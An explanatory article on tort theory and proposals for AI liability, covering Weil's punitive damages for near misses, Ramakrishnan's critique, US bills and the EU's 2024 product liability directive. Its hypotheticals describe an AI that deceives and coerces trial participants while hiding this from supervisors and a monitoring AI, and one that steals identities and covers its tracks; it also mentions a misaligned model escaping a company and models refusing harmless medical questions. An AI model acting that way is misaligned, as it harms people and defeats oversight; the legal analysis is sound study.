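# Deterrence-based AI liability proposals and the civil recourse objection

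## What tort law does, and two accounts of its purpose

Tort law lets injured people sue those who injured them. A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract. Careless driving that breaks a cyclist's leg is a tort, and so are trespass and libel. Some lawyers and legislators now want to use tort law to make developers of artificial intelligence (AI) pay for the risks they create, including the risk of catastrophe. Under the most developed proposal, by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, courts would use punitive damages to charge developers for catastrophes before they happen. The European Union addressed AI liability in two directives, one of which it later withdrew.

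Weil's proposal rests on the deterrence view that tort law is a tool for giving people the right incentives to avoid harm. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, two American law professors, reject this view. According to their civil recourse theory, tort law defines wrongs and gives each victim a right to act against the wrongdoer through the courts. This disagreement is older than the AI proposals.

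### A pedestrian and a delivery robot

Suppose that a delivery robot fails to stop at a crossing, hits a pedestrian and breaks her wrist. She would probably sue the company that operates the robot, and the usual claim would be negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In an American court she has to show four things:

- **Duty.** The company owed her reasonable care, as anyone who runs machines on a public street owes it to the people walking there.
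- **Breach.** The company fell short of that care, for instance by keeping the robot in service after its obstacle sensor began to fail.
- **Causation.** The bad sensor led to the collision. If the robot would have hit her anyway, this part of the claim fails.
- **Injury.** She has a broken wrist.

She loses if any of the four is missing. A company that maintained its robot properly owes her nothing in negligence, even though the robot broke her wrist.

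Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless, so the second item is not required. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, meaning uncommon activities that stay highly risky even when people do them with care. Blasting with explosives is the standard example. If flying rock from a demolition site had broken the pedestrian's wrist, she could recover from the blasting crew however careful it had been. A sidewalk robot would be unlikely to qualify, because ordinary care makes it fairly safe.

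She could also sue the manufacturer under product liability, a claim about defects in the robot rather than the operator's conduct. If this robot left the factory with a miswired brake, the manufacturer is liable however good its quality control was. If she claims instead that the whole model was badly designed, most American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, which is close to a negligence test.

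If she wins, she receives compensatory damages, which are meant to cover her own loss, including the hospital bill, missed wages and pain. In a small number of cases, an American court adds punitive damages, traditionally reserved for malicious or reckless conduct. The traditional test is demanding. In the litigation over the *Exxon Valdez*, the tanker that spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, the jury instructions allowed punitive damages only if the defendant had acted maliciously or in reckless or callous disregard of other people's rights, and recklessness required actual awareness of a grave danger. An operator who read the fault reports and sent the robot out anyway might meet that test, but one who overlooked a failing sensor would not.

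### The deterrence view

An economist studying this accident starts with the company's earlier decision about how much to spend on sensors. If the company spends too little, pedestrians bear most of the cost of the resulting accidents. Economists call this an externality, a cost to people outside the transaction. The delivery price that the company and its customers agree on does not include the cost of the broken wrist. Liability shifts that cost to the company, giving it a reason of its own to prevent the accident.

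Steven Shavell, a Harvard scholar of law and economics, gives the standard model in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002). It assumes that injurers are rational and choose whatever costs them least on average. Society's aim is to minimize the cost of care plus the expected loss from accidents, or *x + p(x)h*, where *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident and *h* is the harm. In Shavell's example, an accident causes a loss of 100. The last column below extends the example to an injurer who pays for only one accident in four.

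| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected loss | Total social cost | Injurer's own cost if liable one time in four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 3.75 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 5.50 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 8.00 |

Moderate care is best. Going from no care to moderate care costs 3 and reduces expected losses by 5, but going from moderate to high care costs another 3 and reduces them by only 2. Under this model, the best level of care therefore still allows some accidents, because preventing them would cost more than the accidents do.

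Without liability, the company takes no care, because care costs it money and benefits only other people. Under strict liability, it pays for every accident it causes, so its costs equal society's and it chooses moderate care out of self-interest. Negligence leads to the same choice as long as the court treats moderate care as reasonable care, because the company then owes nothing if it spends 3 on care but expects to pay 15 if it spends nothing.

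The two rules can lead to different amounts of activity. Under negligence, a careful company spends 3 on care, and pedestrians bear the remaining expected loss of 10. If running the robot brings in 5, the company runs it and keeps 2, even though care and accidents together cost 13. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay the whole 13, so it would not run the robot. Economists therefore consider strict liability particularly useful where an activity stays dangerous even when people do it carefully.

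All of this assumes that injurers who ought to pay do pay. But the pedestrian may never find out whose robot hit her, may lack proof, or may decide that a lawsuit is not worth the trouble. The last column of the table shows that once the company pays for only one accident in four, its cheapest course is to take no care. Shavell and the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky built their account of punitive damages on this problem. In *Punitive Damages* (1998), they argue that deterrence ordinarily calls for such damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

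The same reasoning determines the size of the award. If *q* is the chance that the injurer has to pay, total damages should be the harm multiplied by 1/*q*. Suppose a company causes $100,000 of harm and has a one-in-four chance of being held liable. With compensatory damages alone, it expects to pay $25,000. Multiplying the damages by four gives an award of $400,000, of which $100,000 is compensatory and $300,000 is punitive, and the expected payment rises to $100,000, equal to the harm. In the table, quadrupled damages return the injurer's costs to 15, 13 and 14, so moderate care is again the cheapest choice. Jeremy Bentham had a version of the idea by 1802, and Gary Becker's 1968 article on the economics of crime made it prominent among modern economists.

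Malice plays no part in this calculation. The *Exxon Valdez* spill was certain to be noticed and traced to its owner, so the chance of liability, and therefore the multiplier, was close to one. The formula would add almost nothing to compensation, however reckless the company had been. Yet a company that is merely careless should pay several times the harm if its accidents usually go untraced. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge the tension with existing law, which considers how reprehensible the conduct was and how rich the defendant is. They mention a separate deterrence reason for punishing malice, which is to take away the illicit gain people get from malicious acts. They are doubtful about punishing corporations this way, because shareholders and customers often pay while the culpable employees pay nothing extra.

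The formula also has practical limits. It ignores the cost of litigation, and when lawsuits are expensive, the multiplier that deters best may differ from the one that minimizes total social costs. It also depends on the injurer being able to pay. A $400,000 award deters a company with $50,000 in assets little more than a $50,000 award would. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and a large enough catastrophe would leave any company unable to pay in full.

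### Civil recourse theory

Goldberg and Zipursky start from the pedestrian's complaint, which is that the company mistreated her and does not concern society's total accident costs. In *Torts as Wrongs* (2010), they argue that scholars of nearly every school are wrong to treat tort law as a system for allocating losses, whether for the sake of efficiency, justice or compensation. They instead treat wrongs as the foundation of tort law and define every tort as a "legal, relational, civil, and injury-inclusive wrong."

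A tort is a *legal* wrong because it must be recognized in what the 2020 book *Recognizing Wrongs* calls "an authoritative legal source," such as a statute or a line of court decisions. Much bad behavior has no such recognition. A tort is *civil* because the victim, not a prosecutor, has the power to respond. It is *injury-inclusive* because it always involves injuring someone or failing to prevent someone's injury, so carelessness alone is not a complete tort.

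The classic illustration of what *relational* means is a 1928 New York case, *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*. Railroad guards helping a man onto a moving train knocked a package out of his arms. It held fireworks, which exploded, and some scales fell on Helen Palsgraf, who was standing well away on the platform. She lost because, although the guards may have been careless toward the man, nothing about the package suggested a danger to her, and the court held that she could not base her claim on a wrong to somebody else. On this understanding, a defendant owes tort duties to particular people or classes of people, and only those people can sue when a duty is breached.

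An injury in this sense need not be a loss. A landowner can sue a stranger for trespass for walking across a field without permission, even if the stranger does no damage. Some losses also give no right to sue, even when they are foreseeable. A baker who opens a better shop across the road from an old one may foreseeably ruin it, but commits no tort. Goldberg and Zipursky count both kinds of case against loss-based theories.

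According to Goldberg and Zipursky's *Rights and Responsibility in the Law of Torts* (2012), the pedestrian has a right that others not injure her in the ways tort law forbids. When the company violates that right, she gains a legal power to hold it liable. She has this power because the state owes its citizens an avenue of recourse against those who wrong them. *Morality and Institutional Detail in the Law of Torts* (2021) quotes the principle from the book that a person whose right another has violated may "enlist the state's aid in enforcing that right" against the violator. She may also decide not to sue, perhaps because she accepts an apology or cannot face a year of litigation, and no official will then sue on her behalf.

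The victim's freedom to choose whether to sue separates civil recourse theory from corrective justice, the leading philosophical account before it, which the Canadian scholar Ernest Weinrib and others defend. According to corrective justice, a wrongdoer has a duty to repair the harm, and a court that awards damages enforces a duty that already exists. On this view, the robot company already owes the pedestrian repair on the morning after the accident and fails her for as long as it waits, whereas civil recourse theory implies that the company is now open to a claim, which she may decide whether to pursue. In *Recognizing Wrongs*, Goldberg and Zipursky aim to replace both corrective justice and the economic account.

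### How the two accounts fit a lawsuit

Civil recourse theory explains some ordinary features of tort litigation more easily than the economic account does. Suppose a witness filmed the collision and is outraged by it. She cannot sue, even if the pedestrian does nothing and the company learns nothing. Goldberg and Zipursky explain that the company did not wrong the witness. A deterrence theorist can say that victims usually know most about their own injuries and have the strongest motive to sue. That is a sensible reason to rely on victims, but it does not explain why the law bars everyone else from suing when the victim chooses not to.

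If the robot races through a crowd with a dead sensor and touches nobody, the conduct is as careless as before, but there is no tort. On the civil recourse account, this is because nobody has suffered the injury that would complete the wrong. The economist has a better reply here, which is that damages for actual accidents also give companies a reason to avoid near misses. A company that faces a 10% chance of paying 100 expects to pay 10 each time it takes the risk, whether or not the robot hits anyone. This reply holds only if the company could pay the damages for an accident.

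Damages also go to the plaintiff, as we would expect if they are her redress. For deterrence, only the amount the company pays matters, so the money could just as well go to the treasury, except that victims would then have little reason to sue. Under the multiplier, the plaintiff even collects money for other people's accidents. The extra $300,000 that the pedestrian receives in the earlier example stands for three other accidents for which the company escaped liability.

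The economic account better explains the content of the rules. When courts decide whether care was reasonable, they often weigh the burden of a precaution against the risk it would remove, much as in Shavell's table. Strict liability for blasting, which makes even careful people pay, also looks more like a price than a response to wrongdoing. In *The Distorted Reality of Civil Recourse Theory*, Calnan (2012) charges Goldberg and Zipursky with ignoring how much instrumental reasoning judges have built into negligence over a century. Calnan is sympathetic to a wrongs-based view of tort law, but concludes that the modern law is a "disjointed patchwork" serving both private and public ends. The objection has force against civil recourse theory because the theory is meant to describe the law as it stands.

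Civil recourse theory is less hostile to deterrence than critics sometimes suggest. *Twenty-First Century Tort Theories* (Rustad, 2013) attributes to it the claim that tort law's only legitimate role is to empower victims to rectify wrongs against them. But the book defending the theory, as quoted in *Tort Law and Civil Recourse* (Geistfeld, 2020), says that tort law exists to "define and prohibit certain forms of mistreatment" as well as to let victims seek redress in court. People issue prohibitions in the hope that others will obey them, and fear of a judgment is one reason to obey. So the theory leaves room for tort law to deter, and denies only that deterrence is what makes it tort law. A judgment for the pedestrian is still a tort judgment if the company has closed and will never operate another robot, whereas a fine for running robots with faulty sensors is not one, even though it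 deters.

Shavell grants that corrective justice matters a good deal to people, especially after accidents, and that a measure of social welfare could include it, though he usually leaves it out to keep the analysis simple. If it were included, fairness would count as one component of welfare, because people want it. Goldberg and Zipursky hold that the plaintiff has a claim because she was wronged, and that without a wrong she has none, even if allowing one would give future injurers better incentives.

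## Weil's proposal to charge AI developers for catastrophes in advance

Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at Touro University, proposes to get around the judgment-proof problem by having courts charge AI developers before a catastrophe, while they can still pay. He posted the idea in January 2024 as *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The current manuscript, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, is due to appear in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027. According to the Berkman Klein Center's notice for a talk at Harvard, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Weil was presenting a combination of strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance in February 2026, all of which he had already proposed in the first draft.

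### Why negligence and compensation fall short

Weil thinks liability should suit AI well because people will often be able to trace an AI accident to a particular system and the company that built it, unlike a flood, which nobody can trace to one power station's emissions. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the first draft, he finds two obstacles in existing American law.

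To prove negligence, the plaintiff has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented her injury. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe, so there may be no such precaution to name, and Weil says that current law does not count declining to build the system as one. In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) draws a comparison with a driver whose SUV hits a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to be just as narrow with AI developers, asking only whether they used well-established safety techniques.

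Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks Weil is wrong about negligence. Ramakrishnan (2026) points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts do sometimes find that a defendant should not have carried on an activity at all. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no AI developer that had defended itself by calling its model's dangerous behavior unpredictable. When a family sued OpenAI over a teenager's suicide, the company answered that it had tested the model thoroughly.

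The drug cases give this argument only limited support. It is easier to show negligence in releasing a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use than in releasing a model that helps millions of people but carries a small chance of disaster. A jury could find the model's release reasonable, and a negligence claim would then fail however bad the accident was.

The other obstacle is that nobody can collect damages after a large enough catastrophe. Human extinction would leave no plaintiffs, and a much smaller disaster could still bankrupt the developer and exceed any insurance policy. Weil calls these uninsurable risks. He believes they account for most of the expected harm from AI, so a developer that paid for every other accident would still pay for only a small part of the risk it creates.

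### Charging for near misses

Strict liability would deal with the problem of proof. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes that the law treat the development of frontier AI (the most capable models) as abnormally dangerous, like blasting or keeping a pet tiger. He considers such development clearly uncommon because it needs so much computing power, but he expects a dispute about how risky it remains when developers take reasonable care.

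Ramakrishnan sees more obstacles than that. Courts have generally applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things, not those who sell them, and dangerous AI capabilities may soon be common. These are obstacles for courts, but a legislature could declare frontier AI abnormally dangerous by statute.

Strict liability does not solve the problem of awards that nobody can collect, so Weil proposes punitive damages in near-miss cases, which are lawsuits over a limited harm that shows the same system could have caused a catastrophe. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky new drug that cannot recruit enough people honestly. The system deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors and from a weaker AI system that monitors it. The drug makes the participants very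 ill, and they sue. A system with more ambitious aims might have concealed its deception until it could do far more damage, and the people who deployed this one probably could not have been confident that the harm would be this limited.

Suppose 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, $10 million in all, and the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that catastrophe is $2 billion. Weil would add this sum to the compensation as punitive damages, so each participant would receive another $20 million, or 200 times her loss. In the first draft, he suggested that legislation could divert part of such awards to an AI safety fund.

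To do this, American courts would have to award punitive damages without malice or recklessness and base them on harm that never happened. Weil acknowledges that the second change has no precedent. Even the multiplier that Polinsky and Shavell defend only makes up for injuries that did occur. Courts have also been reluctant to let punitive damages reach a high multiple of compensation. A court could classify AI as abnormally dangerous without disturbing the rest of tort law, but Weil sees no way for it to relax the rules on punitive damages for AI alone. He therefore thinks this part of the plan is more likely to come from a legislature, which could also announce the rule before the first accident.

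### The formula

Real cases will involve different people with different injuries, and some of those injuries will say more than others about the risk of catastrophe. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each plaintiff's punitive award:

*S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)*

| Symbol | Meaning | Clinical trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *S* | Punitive damages for one plaintiff | $20 million |
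| *N* | Expected harm from uninsurable catastrophes, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the company trained or deployed the system | $2 billion |
| *CP* | This plaintiff's compensatory damages | $100,000 |
| *CT* | Total harm from the system that the company could pay for | $10 million |
| *EP* | Elasticity of the catastrophe risk with respect to this plaintiff's injury | Equal to *EA* |
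| *EA* | Average elasticity across all the injuries the company could pay for | Equal to *EP* |

The elasticity measures how much precautions against an injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophe risk, the elasticity is 1. If they cut the catastrophe risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.

Weil gives no numbers for a mixed case, so the figures here are hypothetical. Suppose that the clinical-trial system also made billing errors that cost other people $10 million, and that fixing the billing would not reduce the risk of catastrophe. *CT* is now $20 million. The elasticity is 1 for the trial injuries and 0 for the billing errors, so the average is 0.5. Each participant still receives $20 million in punitive damages ($2 billion × 1/200 × 2), and the billing victims receive only compensation. Without the elasticities, billing errors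 alone could trigger a punitive award, and the company could lower its chance of paying one by fixing its billing software without changing the deceptive system.

However, the formula compares elasticities only with each other. If every plaintiff has the same kind of injury, *EP/EA* equals 1 and the company owes the full $2 billion, whether the elasticity is 1 or 0.01. Weil deals with weak links between the small harm and the large one at an earlier stage, by allowing punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the large one. He acknowledges a loophole in that a company that prevents every small accident pays no punitive damages, even if the catastrophe is as likely as before.

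### Rare near misses and uncertain risks

Weil's example starts after the participants have fallen ill, but a developer has to decide what to do before knowing whether there will be an accident. Suppose the injuries had only a 10% chance of happening. This assumption and the arithmetic that follows are not Weil's. A $2 billion award would then cost the developer $200 million on average, against $2 billion of expected catastrophic harm. To match that harm, the award would have to be ten times larger.

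Whether the formula makes this correction depends on how *CT* is calculated. Weil defines it as the compensable harm that was *expected*, which here is 10% of $10 million. But he says that a court estimating it need only work out how much compensable harm the system has actually done, and he calculates his clinical-trial figures the same way.

| | *CT* is the harm that occurred | *CT* is the harm expected beforehand |
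| --- | --- | --- |
| *CT* | $10 million | $1 million |
| Award per participant | $20 million | $200 million |
| Total punitive award | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Developer's expected payment | $200 million | $2 billion |

Weil's definition, rather than his shortcut, gives the correct award for deterrence. But under the definition, awards grow as near misses become rarer, and few companies could pay $20 billion, so the plan runs into the judgment-proof problem again. A developer with $5 billion in assets and a 10% chance of losing all of it expects to lose $500 million, a quarter of the $2 billion risk it creates.

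*N* is harder to estimate than *CT*. Weil suggests that experts list the ways the system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would test whether the system is capable of it, estimate how likely a capable system would be to do it, and multiply that probability by the harm. The total would be a lower bound, since the experts will have missed some possibilities. Small disagreements about probability can change the damages by billions of dollars. In the clinical-trial case, the punitive damages would be $200 million if the chance of catastrophe is put at 0.02%, and $20 billion if it is put at 2%.

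Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk rests on some estimate of its size, and that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make that estimate because it has seen how the system failed. His own rules weaken the second point. *N* is the risk as it looked at the time of training or deployment, so experts may use the accident to decide which dangers to examine, but not to raise their estimates of how likely those dangers were. The first point is sound, but a jury has to put a figure on the risk, while a regulator who orders a security test only has to believe that the test is worth its cost.

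*The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) lists cases that liability handles badly, among them foreign developers with no local assets and governments that use AI themselves. Weil also concedes that the scheme works poorly if near misses are unlikely. This concession is the most damaging, because a system that is good at hiding its aims may give no warning before it causes a catastrophe. Weil sees no strong reason to expect this. Some warnings do occur, and Ramakrishnan cites what he calls the first known case of a misaligned model escaping from a frontier company and causing trouble outside it.

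An economic model by Chen and Hua, published in *The Economic Journal*, partly supports Weil. In the model, making developers pay more than the actual harm for ordinary losses can leave society better off, even when it reduces their spending on research. But when developers can direct research specifically at extreme risks, no liability rule produces the ideal result, and regulation that limits those risks can do better.

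### Compulsory insurance

Some developers may take reckless risks because they do not believe their systems are dangerous. Weil therefore proposes that legislatures require developers to carry liability insurance, with the required coverage increasing with a model's dangerous capabilities, as predicted before training and measured before deployment. A developer could not proceed unless it found affordable insurance or raised enough capital from investors to insure itself. The insurer would probably be more cautious than the developer, and the developer would have to pay the premium before any accident.

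Weil opposes giving AI developers the cap on liability that came with compulsory insurance in American nuclear law. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear operators to buy a limited amount of insurance and leaves the public to bear the rest of the risk. He argues that this can make sense for power stations, because engineers know how to run them safely, but that AI developers should bear the full risk because nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe.

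An insurer, like the developer, would be unable to pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe, so that risk affects the premium only through the punitive damages the insurer expects in near-miss cases. If the insurer expects few near misses, it will charge little for the risk.

Insurance does not always make companies more careful, since an insured company has less to lose. Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's own efforts, such as monitoring its clients or refusing to cover them, outweigh this effect. Critics have documented insurers that underpriced risks to win business or helped clients hide information. Trout thinks insurance could do a lot of good in frontier AI, but only under a carefully designed mandate. The mandate would focus on catastrophes and encourage the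 industry to form a specialized insurer, ideally one that the developers own jointly. It would also bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they cover. Weil's self-insurance option looks much like a captive, since in both cases no outsider has money at stake and a reason to refuse coverage.

Many tort scholars favor strict liability for AI because AI decisions are hard to explain in court. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that these scholars overlook how much strict liability could raise the cost of insuring against injury, which could hurt the people the rule is supposed to protect.

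### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan judges liability rules mostly by how well they prevent harm, and concludes that negligence would do better than strict liability. His main reason is that AI benefits many people who never pay the developer. Suppose a company is deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If it has to pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm himself, it will make the model refuse too often, because it pays for all the harm from answering but receives only some of the benefits. Under negligence, it pays only if answering was unreasonable.

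Weil had replied to a similar argument in 2024, in a response to an article Ramakrishnan co-wrote. He said that if AI benefits outsiders, the government should subsidize those benefits directly, as Congress already does with billions of dollars, rather than let developers pass their risks on to others. Ramakrishnan now responds that a general subsidy would not help, because however much the company received, it would still save money by having its model refuse the question about medicine. Only a subsidy for particular answers in particular circumstances would change that, and no legislature is likely to write one.

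The objection is strongest against strict liability for everyday AI harms, and a rule limited to abnormally dangerous capabilities would not affect the medicine question. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide which capabilities are abnormally dangerous. An AI system that can attack a power grid on its own is dangerous, but the ability to find software flaws also helps people defend the grid.

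He also argues from bankruptcy. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% chance of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, it would choose the more profitable release, since either disaster would ruin it. Under negligence, it has a reason to be careful, since extra care might persuade a jury that it owes nothing. This argument works against strict liability alone, but less well against Weil's full plan, under which *N* would be $10 billion for the safer release and $50 billion for the other. The developer would then have a reason to choose the safer release if a near miss was likely enough and it could pay the award.

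Ramakrishnan's last objection applies to negligence too. A company that investigates the dangers of its product creates evidence that plaintiffs can later use against it, and proof that it knew of a risk can expose it to punitive damages. He finds this especially worrying in AI, because the developers have most of the expertise needed to understand the risks. Weil has argued that strict liability encourages safety research, since a company that pays for every accident gains from any discovery that prevents one, whereas under negligence it need only follow established practice. Both effects could occur at once, since a developer might fund research into safer methods and still avoid tests that would estimate the chance of catastrophe. Weil's definition of *N* helps a little, because it includes what the company should have known as well as what it knew, but if the company never ran a test,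 a jury cannot easily determine what the test would have shown.

Ramakrishnan would help plaintiffs within negligence law by changing what they have to prove. If a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by doing something that would be a crime if a human did it, the jury could find the developer careless without further evidence. The clinical-trial participants could probably use this rule. For catastrophic risks, he wants regulation that requires developers to investigate dangers, with independent experts checking their work.

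### American bills in 2025 and 2026

Legislators have shown more interest in strict liability and product liability than in charging for near misses. Weil helped design Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which covers AI conduct that would be a tort if a human did it. In Weil's example, a user tells an AI system to start a profitable internet business, and the system steals people's identities and covers its tracks. If neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen this, the developer would be liable without proof of carelessness. If a tort requires a state of mind, such as intent, the court would presume the system had it when similar conduct would show it in a human, unless the developer proved otherwise.

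Most of the other measures Ramakrishnan lists deal with harms that have already reached the courts, such as suicides after conversations with chatbots. The AI-LEAD Act, a 2025 federal bill, would let people sue developers on product liability principles. A Michigan bill would allow punitive damages for minors harmed by companion chatbots. A California law stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. California and New York have also passed laws on catastrophic risk, but these require safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers.

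A model bill from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, comes closer to Weil's concern with catastrophe. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, caused $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Its key provisions include neither punitive damages for near misses nor compulsory insurance. A large developer could pay for a disaster near these thresholds, but not for the trillion-dollar catastrophe in Weil's example. The bill also would not apply to his clinical trial if all 100 participants survived.

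## The European Union's two liability directives

While American legislatures debate strict liability for AI, the European Union has already adopted it for defective AI products. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a product liability directive from 1985. A directive is an EU law that each member state must write into its national law. A second measure, the proposed AI Liability Directive, would have helped people sue over harms that product liability does not cover, but the European Commission, the EU's executive body, withdrew it in 2025.

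To see how the 2024 directive works, suppose a woman in Germany with diabetes uses an app that recommends insulin doses. An American company launches the app in January 2027, runs it on its own servers and lets it learn from users' readings. She takes a recommended dose that is far too high, loses consciousness and breaks her arm. She later develops an anxiety disorder. The same fault wipes years of private health records from her phone.

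### Who is liable, and for what

The new directive classifies software as a product, which lawyers used to dispute. This includes AI systems and applies whether the software runs on a phone or in the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The directive exempts open-source software developed and supplied outside any commercial activity, but the exemption doesn't cover free apps that collect personal data for advertising.

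Information is not a product under the directive, however, so the woman would have no claim if she had relied on an e-book for the wrong dose. A general chatbot that told her the same dose would be a harder case, because the chatbot is software but its answer looks like information. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, an article on the German law, expects courts will have to work out when software faults give rise to damages.

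The woman can sue the app's developer. If the app was built on another company's AI model, and a defect in that model made the app defective, she can also sue that company and recover her whole loss from either. Since the app's developer is American, she can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU. If she cannot identify a liable company in the EU, she can ask the distributor to name one, and the distributor becomes liable if it fails to do so within a month. The same rule covers an app store that leads ordinary consumers to think the store is the supplier. A business that substantially modifies someone else's product and supplies it to others counts as a manufacturer, which could include a company that retrains a general model to give dosing advice.

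Her broken arm, hospital bills and lost wages all count as damage. So does the anxiety disorder, if it is a medically recognised condition and a doctor certifies it. She can claim for the lost records because she did not use them for work, though she may have no loss to claim if she can restore them from a free backup. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. She also no longer has to bear the first €500 of any property damage; *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) lists this deduction among the abolished rules.

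The directive has wide exclusions. Only natural persons can claim, so a company whose systems an AI agent has damaged cannot claim under it. The directive does not cover damage to the defective product itself, to property the owner uses only for work, or to professional data. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. If an AI financial adviser had lost the woman's savings, she would have to rely on some other law. The directive provides for compensation and does not mention punitive damages.

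### Proving the defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts apply this test from the standpoint of the public at large, so a developer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable malfunction in its terms of use. A safer later version does not prove that the earlier one was defective. An injured person does not have to name a precaution that would have prevented the injury, a requirement that Weil thinks will defeat many negligence claims against AI developers.

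The European Union has adjusted the test in two ways for software that changes after release. First, courts take into account a product's ability to learn. According to the recitals (the numbered statements of reasons that precede the articles), a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm from that behaviour. Second, manufacturers stay responsible for as long as they can update the product. If a March update introduced the dosing error, the developer cannot defend itself by proving that the January version was safe. It may also be liable for failing to supply a necessary security update, though not if the woman ignored one it sent her.

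She still needs evidence, and most of it is on the developer's servers. She must first present enough facts to make her claim plausible, perhaps her glucose readings, the recommended dose and the hospital's report. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence such as test results and logs. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in a form she can understand. The developer has a similar right to evidence she holds.

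In principle the woman has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Five rebuttable presumptions make this easier.

| What happens in the case | What the court presumes |
| --- | --- |
| The developer fails to disclose evidence that it had to disclose | The app was defective |
| She shows that the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The app was defective |
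| She shows that an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the harm | The app was defective |
| The app was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of harm | The defect caused the harm |
| Despite disclosure, technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and she shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The app was defective, the defect caused the harm, or both |

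If the app recommended ten times her usual dose, she could probably rely on the presumption for obvious malfunctions. If the dose was only slightly too high and experts could not explain why the system chose it, she would need the presumption for complex cases. She would not have to explain how the AI works or why that makes her case hard to prove. The developer could still rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that she typed in the wrong glucose reading.

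The threshold for complex cases may vary by country. A law firm's survey, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that the Finnish and Swedish drafts drop the word "excessive", so ordinary difficulty might be enough. The directive generally forbids states from adopting rules stricter or more lenient than its own. Another law firm's survey, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), suggests that courts may have to decide whether dropping the word is lawful.

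### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Even if the app was defective and injured her, the developer can avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development risk defence. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so the developer is liable if a published test would have revealed the dosing error, even if none of its engineers had read about it.

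This defence could matter a great deal for AI, because researchers often cannot predict how a model will behave. A developer might argue that everyone knew models sometimes fail, but nobody could have found this particular failure. The woman could cite the recital on unexpected behaviour, but her argument would be weaker, because the defence is in a binding article and a recital only helps courts interpret the articles.

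The European Union lets member states keep existing laws that exclude the development risk defence, and adopt new exclusions for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies them. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, that Hungary limits it for medicines, and that Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A user in Finland could therefore win a case that a user in Germany would lose on the same facts.

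The injured person has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her right to compensation ends ten years after the product went on the market unless she has already sued, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification, even one that results from the AI system's own continued learning, restarts the ten- or 25-year period, but a routine update does not.

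### Which countries have complied

EU member states must bring the new directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The new rules cover products that companies first supply in the EU after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December in the original text. The 1985 directive still governs older products, so an AI system released in 2025 would probably come under the new rules only after a substantial modification.

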